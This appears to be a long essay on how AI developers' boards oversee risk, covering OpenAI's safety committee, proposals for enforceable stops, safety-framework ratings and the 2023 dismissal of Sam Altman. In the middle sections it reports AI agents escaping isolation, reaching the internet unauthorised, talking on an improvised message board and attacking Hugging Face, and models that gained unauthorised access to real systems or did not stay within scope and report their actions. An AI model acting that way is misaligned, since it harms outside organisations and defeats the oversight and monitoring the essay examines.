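At OpenAI, the Foundation chooses the company's entire board and shares many members with it. Disagreement therefore has to come from within the Foundation. Christiano is the clearest source of it because he has put his estimate of the risk in writing, can judge technical evidence for himself, and doesn't owe his reputation to the company. He can speak at the company's board meetings, but he can vote only at the Foundation and on its safety committee. If the committee's other members simply defer to him on technical questions, they will replace management's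 view with his, so the committee will get the most from him if some of them know enough to tell him when he is wrong.

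## The case that a board's power matters more than its make-up

Christiano's vote on OpenAI's safety committee matters only if the committee hears about a dangerous model in time and can stop it without wrecking the company. Some critics therefore think the debate over who should sit on boards is misdirected, because a varied board and a lopsided one will behave much alike if neither can find out what is going on or enforce its decisions.

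Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) develop this view at length in *Who Can Say No?*. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and interrupt it in time to change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. By this definition, a director has no control if they can only warn, or can order a halt only after thousands of people have downloaded the model.

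Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish this institutional control from technical control, which is the engineers' ability to monitor a system and shut it down. Someone needs information, authority, independence and time to decide that the engineers should use that ability. Choosing directors carefully may give a board independence and members who can understand the information they receive, but it doesn't give the board authority or time.

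### A stop that someone has used

Rosenbacke and colleagues want evidence that a company's directors have the power to halt a release, since many companies could claim this. They think a developer should name the person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement began, and publish a number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. They also think the developer should show that it has used that power or tested it in front of independent observers, and say so if it has done neither.

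In a simple test of the board's power, the safety committee could order the engineers to stop a training run on an unannounced day while an observer times how long they take. The engineers might not know whose orders to follow, or might call the chief executive first.

A large number of stops could mean either that the directors are alert or that the engineers are careless. Rosenbacke and colleagues learn more from decisions that changed after a challenge, before anyone needed to stop anything.

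One of their own examples complicates the case. FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA said afterwards that it needed stronger powers, but a supervisor also has to be willing to use the powers it has, and that depends partly on who the supervisor is. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in the subject. They accept that the theories they draw on don't show that their proposals would work.

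### When managers don't know either

The theory of friendly boards assumes that a chief executive knows the facts and chooses whether to share them. Before OpenAI's most serious accident of 2026, the company's staff had seen some of the facts without understanding them.

In May, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing were supposed to be working in isolation, but they gained unauthorised access to the internet and began communicating through an improvised message board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes what followed. One team noticed the messages that month but didn't realise what they meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. About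 700 agents then spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI didn't discover that its models were responsible until after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

A committee with an absolute veto would not have helped during those weeks unless someone had told it what was happening and why it mattered. Not For Private Gain doesn't know whether OpenAI told the Safety and Security Committee about the earlier escapes. The group also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, though the Foundation has hired people to help make grants. The committee's members are part-time directors, so they probably depend heavily on the company's employees.

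One source of information may since have weakened. In August, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports. Those groups may do the work just as well, but a committee that wants to know about catastrophic risks now has to ask several teams that also have other jobs.

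Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that about two months passed between the first signs of trouble and the audit that revealed their significance. They want developers to publish how long each new generation of models takes to build and how long an independent team takes to check it. No ratio between the two times would prove a model safe. But if checking keeps falling behind, a company will start training its next model before it has understood the problems with the last one. A director who votes to stop may then be voting about a system the company has already replaced.

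### Staff, investors and computing suppliers

Suppose the directors do learn of a danger and order a long halt. They would then need employees to stay. An engineer with $3 million in company shares would lose $300,000 if the halt cut the share price by 10%, and a rival might offer to make up the loss. If several hundred engineers left for this reason, the directors could lose the staff they need to run the company, as OpenAI's board nearly did in 2023.

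But staff don't always push for speed. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team there that tests whether the company's alignment methods work, stayed, but put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A board that halts a project for a good reason might keep some people who would otherwise leave.

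Investors can also put pressure on directors they don't elect. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, slightly more than the Foundation, which leaves about 47% for employees and other investors. A company that keeps needing new money has to consider what its investors think. Customers may also have influence. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both of OpenAI's boards after the restructuring, run companies that are important enough customers for OpenAI to profile on its website. Not For Private Gain describes this as a possible conflict of interest. The conflict may be mild, since a bank that uses OpenAI's models has good reason to want them to be safe.

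Contracts for computing power may be harder to escape. The Information, a technology publication, estimated that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that many of the commitments extend years into the future. If a developer owes $4 billion a month for computers whether it uses them or not, a three-month halt costs $12 billion, not counting lost sales. Directors can vote for the halt, but the company would have to borrow the money to fund it.

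OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, so Rosenbacke and colleagues go too far in concluding that investors' money prevents these companies from slowing down. But the pauses lasted weeks and covered only part of the companies' work, so they don't show that a board could keep a company idle for a year.

### The rival who won't stop

Competition weakens directors' reason to use the power they have. Suppose a board thinks a new model carries a 4% risk that criminals will use it to cause a disaster, and a rival is 90% likely to release an equally useful model within weeks. If the danger depends only on whether criminals can get such a model from any company, holding back lowers the risk from 4% to 3.6%, and the company loses its lead. Directors who all care about public safety could still vote to release.

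The result is different if the danger depends on how each company behaves. Suppose each developer's training runs carry a separate 4% risk that agents will escape and do serious damage. If the rival is again 90% likely to go ahead, the risk of at least one such accident is about 7.5% if the first company continues and 3.6% if it stops. The attack on Hugging Face was an accident of this kind, so competition is a much better excuse for releasing a model than for training one carelessly.

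OpenAI and Anthropic had both written the first kind of reasoning into their safety frameworks, the published policies on how they will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clause in which Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. A board that applies such a clause lets the least careful competitor help set its own company's standards.

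### Who stopped what at OpenAI

The best evidence that a board committee has restrained an AI developer comes from the 2026 trial between Musk and Altman. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, says the details of when and why this happened aren't public.

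OpenAI partly passes the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. It can point to a named person, a number and a power that somebody has used, but not to any dates. A delay is also easier to accept than a refusal, and a committee whose polite requests have been granted doesn't yet know what would happen if the chief executive said no.

There is also some earlier evidence of board involvement. In September 2024, OpenAI said that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company released the model, but reviewing the assessment isn't the same as deciding whether to release it.

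The limits of the committee's authority are also unclear. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's work covered the "entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that harm people's mental health. But OpenAI hasn't published the contract that gives the committee its powers, so outsiders can't check whether the company interprets those powers as broadly as Kolter does.

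OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 look more like management decisions. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company had stopped some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and held back a larger run until 28 August. That account uses "we" throughout for whoever made these choices and doesn't mention the board or the committee.

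Late in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run had got past restrictions on its internet access. As before, the announcement came from the company and named no directors.

The committee has one documented role in the events of that summer. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in July that the committee would oversee the company's review of the attack. Directors can learn a lot from such a review, but this one began after the damage was done.

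OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) that day called it the company's first model to reach the Critical cyber level. Before Altman or his delegate approves a release, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. The committee could have blocked the release and evidently didn't. It may have examined the evidence for days and agreed, or it may have accepted a summary.

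The committee would also have had trouble finding a fixed standard to apply. OpenAI had promised to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, because the existing version didn't specify what safeguards such a model would need. Not For Private Gain points out that the company designated Astra as Critical without making that update. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and described them publicly, but managers were writing the standard while they decided whether the model met it.

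On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done. The model persisted with difficult tasks better than its predecessors, and Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. The report doesn't mention the board or the committee.

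Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for its "seemingly unilateral" decision to scrap the model but argues that no private company should be making that decision. The decision is also awkward for people who think safety depends on directors, since managers seem to have given up a product without a director ordering them to. Managers may have been cautious because they knew the committee could stop them. They may also have feared lawsuits, regulators or another embarrassing accident. We can't tell from public statements which of these explanations is right, so it would be wrong to count the decision as a success for the board or as proof that the company didn't need one.

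### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its first safety policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models' abilities. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy and removed that promise. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

The board probably had a formal part in this. The policy that Stelling and colleagues examined required directors to approve any changes and the company to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If Anthropic followed its rules, its board voted to weaken a restraint on the company after the trustees had a chance to object. Supporters of the change could reply that a pause by one company would have achieved little while others carried on. Either way, Anthropic had a body designed to protect a public mission, but it faced the same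 competition as other companies and dropped the pledge.

Anthropic still paused some work that summer. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own evaluations and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The company said on 31 August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It presented these as company decisions, and it isn't clear whether directors or trustees asked for them.

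It is also hard to tell who at Anthropic is responsible for releases. The older policy had the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve them, while the board and trust received the reports. Kevin Frazier, the law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen anything in the company's prospectus that explicitly required the board to make such decisions. A majority of directors could presumably still intervene, since they can dismiss the chief executive, but that would be a drastic step if they only wanted to delay a product by two weeks.

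### How raters score board oversight

Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI developers from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria. They based the criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Several criteria concern who oversees the managers, and the results for five well-known developers differ widely.

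| Criterion | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee that oversees risk | 90% | 25% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| People whose job is to challenge management | 50% | 25% | 10% or less | 25% | 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
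| Risk governance overall | 35% | 49% | 12% | 15% | 16% |

OpenAI scored 90% because its framework lets the safety committee review decisions and demand information, and lets the board reverse managers' decisions. Naver, a South Korean internet company, got the same score for giving its board or risk committee the final say. Anthropic scored 25% because its directors received safety reports and approved policy changes but it had no designated risk committee, which it has since created. Anthropic's 75% in the next row was for its trust.

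The median company scored 20% for risk governance, while a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 75%. That gap was wider than in any other part of the assessment. Low governance scores are harder to excuse if, as Stelling and colleagues suggest, companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some of the science of measuring AI risk doesn't exist yet.

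These figures are based on companies' documents, and Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may do less or more than they have written down. They also warn that the scores involve judgement and measure whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is. OpenAI scored 90% even though its committee has been criticised for having no known staff. The ratings also don't show whether composition matters, because a board of seven old friends could earn full marks if it had the right committee.

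### Google's nine-day ethics council

Google once tried the opposite approach, with varied members and no authority. On 26 March 2019, it announced an outside council of eight people to advise it on difficult questions about AI, such as facial recognition and fairness. Google chose the members for their diverse perspectives. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, a former American deputy secretary of state, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

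Many employees objected to James because of her statements about transgender rights and immigration, and more than 2,000 people signed a petition for her removal. Some also disliked the choice of a drone executive, a year after staff had protested against Google's work for the American military. Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy, withdrew within days. On 4 April, Google told Vox that the council couldn't work as planned and that the company was ending it. The members had expected to meet four times that year but never met.

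The council didn't last long enough to give any advice, so the episode isn't evidence that a diverse council without authority achieves nothing. It does show how insecure such a council is, since Google had created it by announcement and could abolish it the same way. Members with fixed terms and their own budget could have met anyway.

Employees objected to James even though she could only offer advice, and would surely have objected more if she could have vetoed a product. A company that wants directors with sharply opposed politics may therefore need to protect them from its own staff as well as from its chief executive. The council's make-up did matter a great deal, since one with less controversial members would probably have survived.

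### Auditors who report to the board

One proposed remedy gives directors their own source of information. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) recommends a team inside the company that checks whether the company's risk management works. The team would be independent of senior managers and report to the board, usually through its audit committee.

Schuett bases this on the "Three Lines Model", which most listed companies use. The people who build and sell products form the first line and are responsible for managing the risks. Specialists in areas such as security or compliance form the second line, which helps and challenges the first. Internal auditors form the third. They take no part in the main business, so they can tell the directors whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

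Such a team at OpenAI might have found something worth reporting before July. The company uses automated monitors to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it has acknowledged that these monitors didn't run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. An auditor with a list of safeguards and a list of experiments could have compared the two without deep knowledge of AI.

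Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, though well-run companies may just be more likely to invest in auditors. Schuett acknowledges that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on individuals who can recognise bad practice. Auditors also have no power to stop anything themselves, so a powerless board would learn about more problems but still couldn't prevent them. They would be a good match for OpenAI's committee, which has formal power but seemingly little help.

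Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues examined, OpenAI among them, scored zero for internal audit. Microsoft did best with 50%.

### A binding body outside the company

Others would put some authority beyond the company's control. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) recommend a model based on that body, on which they both serve. Meta set up the Oversight Board to review the company's decisions about what people may post on its platforms. Meta must comply when the Oversight Board rules that a post should stay up or come down, but it may reject the members' policy recommendations.

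Yoshino and Lemos say the Oversight Board has made more than 200 decisions and 300 recommendations, and that by its own count Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. That is a meaningful share, although a company can adopt the easy recommendations and decline the demanding ones. They want similar bodies for AI developers, with funding that the company can't withdraw, members from around the world on fixed terms, and published reasons for every decision. The company could remove members only for cause and would have to respond publicly to every decision.

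Like Google's council, the Oversight Board brings together people with very different backgrounds, and it has survived years of making decisions that some people disliked. Independent money and secure terms probably helped, and the modest scope of its binding power may have helped too. Meta loses little when it restores one post, whereas a developer that had to withhold its best model could lose billions of dollars. A mistake about a post is also easy to reverse, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A body that takes months to publish careful reasons would be better suited to reviewing a company's safety rules than to ruling on a release due within days.

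In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give outside evaluators the access that employees have. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but note that the evaluators can only look and warn. They propose something closer to a bank supervisor, who doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill for pay, can escalate from a question to an order, and can ultimately freeze a product. They want several developers to pay into a common fund for supervisors who could stop training runs above a set size, releases above a set level of capability, and agents working outside a secure test environment.

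They would begin with a contract, because legislation takes time. They admit that a developer facing an expensive stop could pull out, so the contract would bind only willing developers until a law replaced it. They also suggest that the stops take effect only once enough developers have signed, which would reduce the cost to the first to sign.

### The White House accord

The American government has so far chosen a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

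Even a voluntary committee could be an improvement at Google, Meta and xAI, whose frameworks scored 10% or less for board oversight. But a committee at Meta or at SpaceX, which owns xAI, would answer to Zuckerberg or Musk, the person it most needs to restrain. The auditor could have a similar problem if the company it checks also selects and pays it. The energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen millions of dollars, and Andersen approved its misleading accounts, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out.

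The accord also lets the companies meet regularly to agree on safety standards, which they had feared might break competition law. These meetings could ease the problem of the rival that won't stop. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a body to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting, modelled on FINRA, which American stockbrokers fund to regulate themselves. FINRA works because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it, and Austin points out that no such agency will supervise the new body.

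The government has also given directors a new reason to hesitate before slowing development. According to Austin, Trump warned in the weeks before the signing that developers who slowed their work could face "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power". OpenAI still shelved GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing, so a company can evidently hold back one model. But a committee that wanted to stop training for six months, or to agree on a pause with rivals, would need legal advice on how the president might respond, as well as how shareholders might.

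## Why OpenAI's board failed in 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board announced that they had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, a more drastic step than delaying a model. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four gave up their seats.

Almost anyone with a view about boards can cite this case as support. Those who want directors with different outlooks can blame a small, distrustful group that talked mainly to itself. Defenders of founder control can say that outsiders nearly wrecked a company they barely understood. People who want a public mission to prevail can see a charity that lost to its investors. Those who think a board's power matters more than its make-up can point out that the directors had the legal right to act but couldn't make their decision last.

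### Nine directors, then six

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its for-profit company, so investors elected none of the directors. Lawfare calls this board the guarantor of the company's mission. The directors were unpaid, according to Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023).

Few outsiders paid attention to who sat on OpenAI's board. The day after Sam Altman's dismissal, Loeber pieced together its past membership from tax filings and archived web pages in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Elon Musk left in February 2018, after the founders' talks about control failed, and Reid Hoffman and Adam D'Angelo joined that spring. Holden Karnofsky had joined in 2017, when Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he founded, gave OpenAI $30 million. He left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. OpenAI's own pages sometimes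 gave inconsistent lists of directors. On 11 March 2019, for example, a company blog post listed Shivon Zilis, while a new homepage from the same day listed Sue Yoon instead.

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members.

| Director | Background | What happened in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Co-founder and chief executive | Lost both roles in November, then returned as chief executive |
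| Greg Brockman | Co-founder and president, and chair of the board | Lost his seat in November |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-founder and chief scientist | Voted to dismiss Altman, then changed his mind |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, former technology chief of Facebook | Voted to dismiss Altman and stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University centre on security and technology | Voted to dismiss Altman and left |
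| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Voted to dismiss Altman and left |
| Reid Hoffman | Co-founder of LinkedIn and venture capitalist | Left in January |
| Shivon Zilis | Former adviser to OpenAI, close to Musk | Left in March |
| Will Hurd | Former Republican congressman and CIA officer | Left in July |

Hoffman said he left to avoid conflicts with his investments, though a reader's comment on Loeber's timeline cites a Semafor report that Altman forced Hoffman out. Zilis gave no public reason for leaving. Hurd left to run for president.

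Some of the remaining directors had possible conflicts too. D'Angelo's company was developing Poe, a chatbot platform that used OpenAI's models and competed with OpenAI. Toner and McCauley both advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, and Loeber argues that this made their votes too predictable. He gives no example of a vote that the connection explains, and D'Angelo and Sutskever, who didn't share it, voted with them in November.

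### When four votes became enough

If each director has one vote, a majority of nine is five, so Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley would have needed one more supporter while the board was full. They would still have needed one after Hoffman left, because a majority of eight is also five. Zilis's departure reduced the board to seven, which meant four votes could carry any motion. Four votes were still enough after Hurd's departure left six directors.

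In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He had waited because it didn't seem feasible while most of the directors were obviously friendly with Altman. Then several of those directors left in quick succession.

Loeber thinks the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed or had a suitable replacement. The four directors who voted for it would still have been a majority on a board of seven, but a seventh director could have talked one of them out of it or warned Altman.

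The board never filled the empty seats. Willison, in *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding*, summarises a New York Times report that the directors had been fighting for more than a year, partly over who should replace departed colleagues. Both sides had a reason to hold out, because when six directors are split three against three, whoever takes the seventh seat can decide every later dispute, including who gets the eighth. The resulting deadlock can leave a seat empty even when every director would prefer some available candidate to a vacancy.

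### What the directors weren't told

Musk's case went to trial in spring 2026, and several former directors and executives testified about what the board had known. Toner said she found out about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, from screenshots on Twitter. Lopatto, who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner wasn't surprised because she "was used to the board not being very informed about things".

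Zilis remembered more alarm, testifying that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release made without any communication with directors, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis now works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree that OpenAI didn't consult the board.

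Other complaints concerned safety reviews by the Deployment Safety Board, an internal OpenAI panel that was supposed to assess models before release. NeuronFeed, which summarises news reports, says that Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the panel had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes this as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal.

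Field reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Altman also allegedly failed to tell directors he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. A board needs to know about that kind of interest before it can call a chief executive free of conflicts.

The directors had few other ways to learn about problems. Some senior executives took complaints to them, but Bloomberg News reports that employees were wary of doing so because they feared what would happen if Altman found out.

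### Toner's paper and the vote it put at risk

In October 2023, Toner published a research paper with several colleagues that described Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's, according to Fortune (2024). Altman objected. One person told Bloomberg News that Altman worried the Federal Trade Commission, which was investigating OpenAI, might take a director's criticism as a sign of deeper trouble. Toner emailed the other directors about the paper and offered to answer questions.

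Altman's worry was a reasonable one for a chief executive to raise. Sutskever thought it was close to obviously inappropriate for a director to publish the paper, and testified that at one point he supported asking Toner to leave the board.

The directors objected more to how Altman pursued the matter. People familiar with the conversations told Bloomberg News that he gave some directors a false impression of what others thought. In one case, he allegedly told them McCauley had said, "Helen's obviously got to go." McCauley disputed this. An OpenAI spokesperson said the account differed significantly from Altman's recollection. During later talks about his return, Altman reportedly offered to apologise in public for misrepresenting some directors' views. The offer is hard to reconcile with a simple denial, though it isn't quite an admission because it was made during a negotiation.

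McCauley's opinion mattered because the vote to remove Toner would have been close. If removal took four of the six votes, Altman and Brockman needed two more. Toner would not have voted against herself, so even with Sutskever's vote, they needed McCauley or D'Angelo.

If one of the other three directors had left, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would have held three of the remaining five votes, enough to choose every new director if they voted together. If they had then restored the board to nine by adding four people of their choosing, they and their appointees would have held seven seats, and the other two directors could not have blocked any decision.

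No public evidence shows that Altman wanted Toner gone for this reason. But a director who made the same calculation in October 2023 would have realised there might not be another chance to act. Toner has said that by then the directors were already discussing whether to dismiss Altman.

### A memo from one main source

Sutskever gave the independent directors much of their evidence. He had clashed with Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI had reduced his responsibilities that October. One of the directors, probably D'Angelo, asked him to compile a memo. In its 52 pages, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against one another. He feared a leak, so he sent the memo in a form that would disappear. He didn't send it to Altman because, he said, if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

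Most or all of the screenshots in the memo, and several stories about other people, came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer. Sutskever repeated what Murati had told him about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, the start-up programme Altman once ran, without checking with the colleague who had apparently told her. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't checked, he said it hadn't occurred to him. The memo named several people the board might want to interview, but Sutskever did not recall discussing such interviews with the other directors.

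By 2025 he had come to think that second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation". He also said the directors had rushed the process because they lacked experience in board matters.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Field reports that on 16 November the four signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman the next day at a meeting that excluded Brockman, and removed Brockman from the board a few minutes later.

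The public explanation was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". OpenAI's statement, as Fan and Nguyen quote it, also referred to a "deliberative review process", but it gave no examples. The directors may have wanted to protect the employees who had spoken to them, worried about being sued, or disagreed about what to say. About 770 employees had to decide whether to trust four directors whom many of them rarely saw and who had removed their leader without giving details.

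Sutskever said the board held a call on Saturday with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which those leaders would take over OpenAI. He said he opposed the idea, the other directors were more supportive, and practical obstacles soon ended the talks. Marketing AI Institute quotes Toner's reply that she hadn't arranged the call and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support.

OpenAI's executives warned the directors that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that this could be consistent with the mission. A nonprofit created to make AI benefit everyone might have to close its own company in some circumstances, and Sutskever accepted that in principle. But he thought this clearly wasn't such a case, and Toner's answer was a very poor way to persuade staff to stay.

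The directors had chosen Murati to reassure those staff, but she never defended the decision. Khaleej Times reports that she wanted Altman to remain chief executive and pressed the board for a fuller justification. Toner said Murati was checking the wind before she took a side, and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner added that Murati seemed uninterested in telling her own team how much her complaints had influenced the directors.

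By Sunday night the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming site Twitch. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, offered everyone at OpenAI a job at Microsoft, where they could keep working for Altman. More than 750 employees eventually signed a letter threatening to take the jobs, according to Field. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who hadn't expected staff to feel strongly either way, signed too.

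After that, only three of the four directors who had made the decision still defended it. On 21 November they agreed to Altman's return as chief executive. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former American treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. The departing directors had pushed for D'Angelo to stay so that someone on the board would remember what had happened.

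### What the investigation found

Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee of the new board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of their findings in March 2024, but not their full report.

WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion and had accurately described its reasons in its public statement. It also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important people, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. They had expected the dismissal to ease the company's management problems and hadn't foreseen that it would destabilise OpenAI. OODA Loop (2024) quotes Taylor as saying that the review found the directors had acted in good faith.

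On the same day, Altman rejoined the board along with three new directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who ran the delivery company Instacart. OpenAI also strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. If the hotline had existed in 2023, staff who were afraid of Altman might have reached the directors without going through Murati or Sutskever, though anonymous complaints are harder to check.

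WilmerHale found that the directors had not acted out of worry about the safety of OpenAI's products, the speed of its work or its finances, and some readers took this as a rebuttal of Toner and McCauley. In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that Altman's behaviour had undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols. *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (Reuters, 2024) describes the reply from Taylor and Summers, who rejected the former directors' claims and cited the review.

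The two positions are closer than they sound, because a board can dismiss a chief executive for dishonesty without believing that any particular product is unsafe. Toner said in 2024 that all four directors had concluded "we just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us", and WilmerHale also found that the dismissal followed from a loss of trust. People still disagree about whether Altman deserved to lose that trust. WilmerHale's published findings don't settle this, because they don't cover whether he misled directors about ChatGPT, the start-up fund or Toner's paper.

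The full report may deal with all three. Taylor and Summers had no part in the original dispute, and Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt their independence. But Altman was already running the company again by the time they commissioned the investigation. If they had found that he had lied, they would have had to reopen a crisis that had nearly driven out most of the staff.

### What witnesses said in 2026

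Field reports that Toner testified at the trial about Altman's "resistance" to oversight and his "manipulation" of the board's processes. Toner also said that Sutskever's and Murati's complaints had substantially strengthened the directors' own. McCauley also testified to concerns about Altman's truthfulness. Atkins (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* that a former director who had voted to dismiss Altman used the phrase "toxic culture of lying" before the jury.

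Murati gave the most specific example. Peters reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* that Altman told Murati OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. According to Futurism, a lawyer asked her whether Altman's statement was true, and she answered "no".

This seems to be an episode involving the GPT-4 Turbo model that Sutskever described in his memo. If so, the memo and the testimony don't corroborate each other, because Sutskever got the story from Murati. He never spoke to Jason Kwon, the executive whose opinion Altman had supposedly misreported. In 2025, Sutskever said he didn't know whether the model had gone through the panel, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

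Murati also described her concerns as "completely management related". So although she supplied much of the evidence for the dismissal, she neither asked for the dismissal nor supported it afterwards. The directors might have learned this earlier if they had told her plainly what they were planning.

Altman told the court there had been misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). He also criticised how the directors had removed him. Sutskever said he had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. Taylor, who chairs both the company's board and the OpenAI Foundation, testified after Sutskever. Taylor's fullest published account of the dismissal is still the one he gave in 2024.

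Most of these people had something at stake. Murati and Sutskever have each founded an AI company that competes with OpenAI, although Sutskever also estimated that his remaining share of OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision for which they had been heavily criticised. Taylor chaired OpenAI, which was being sued for tens of billions of dollars and hoped to list its shares.

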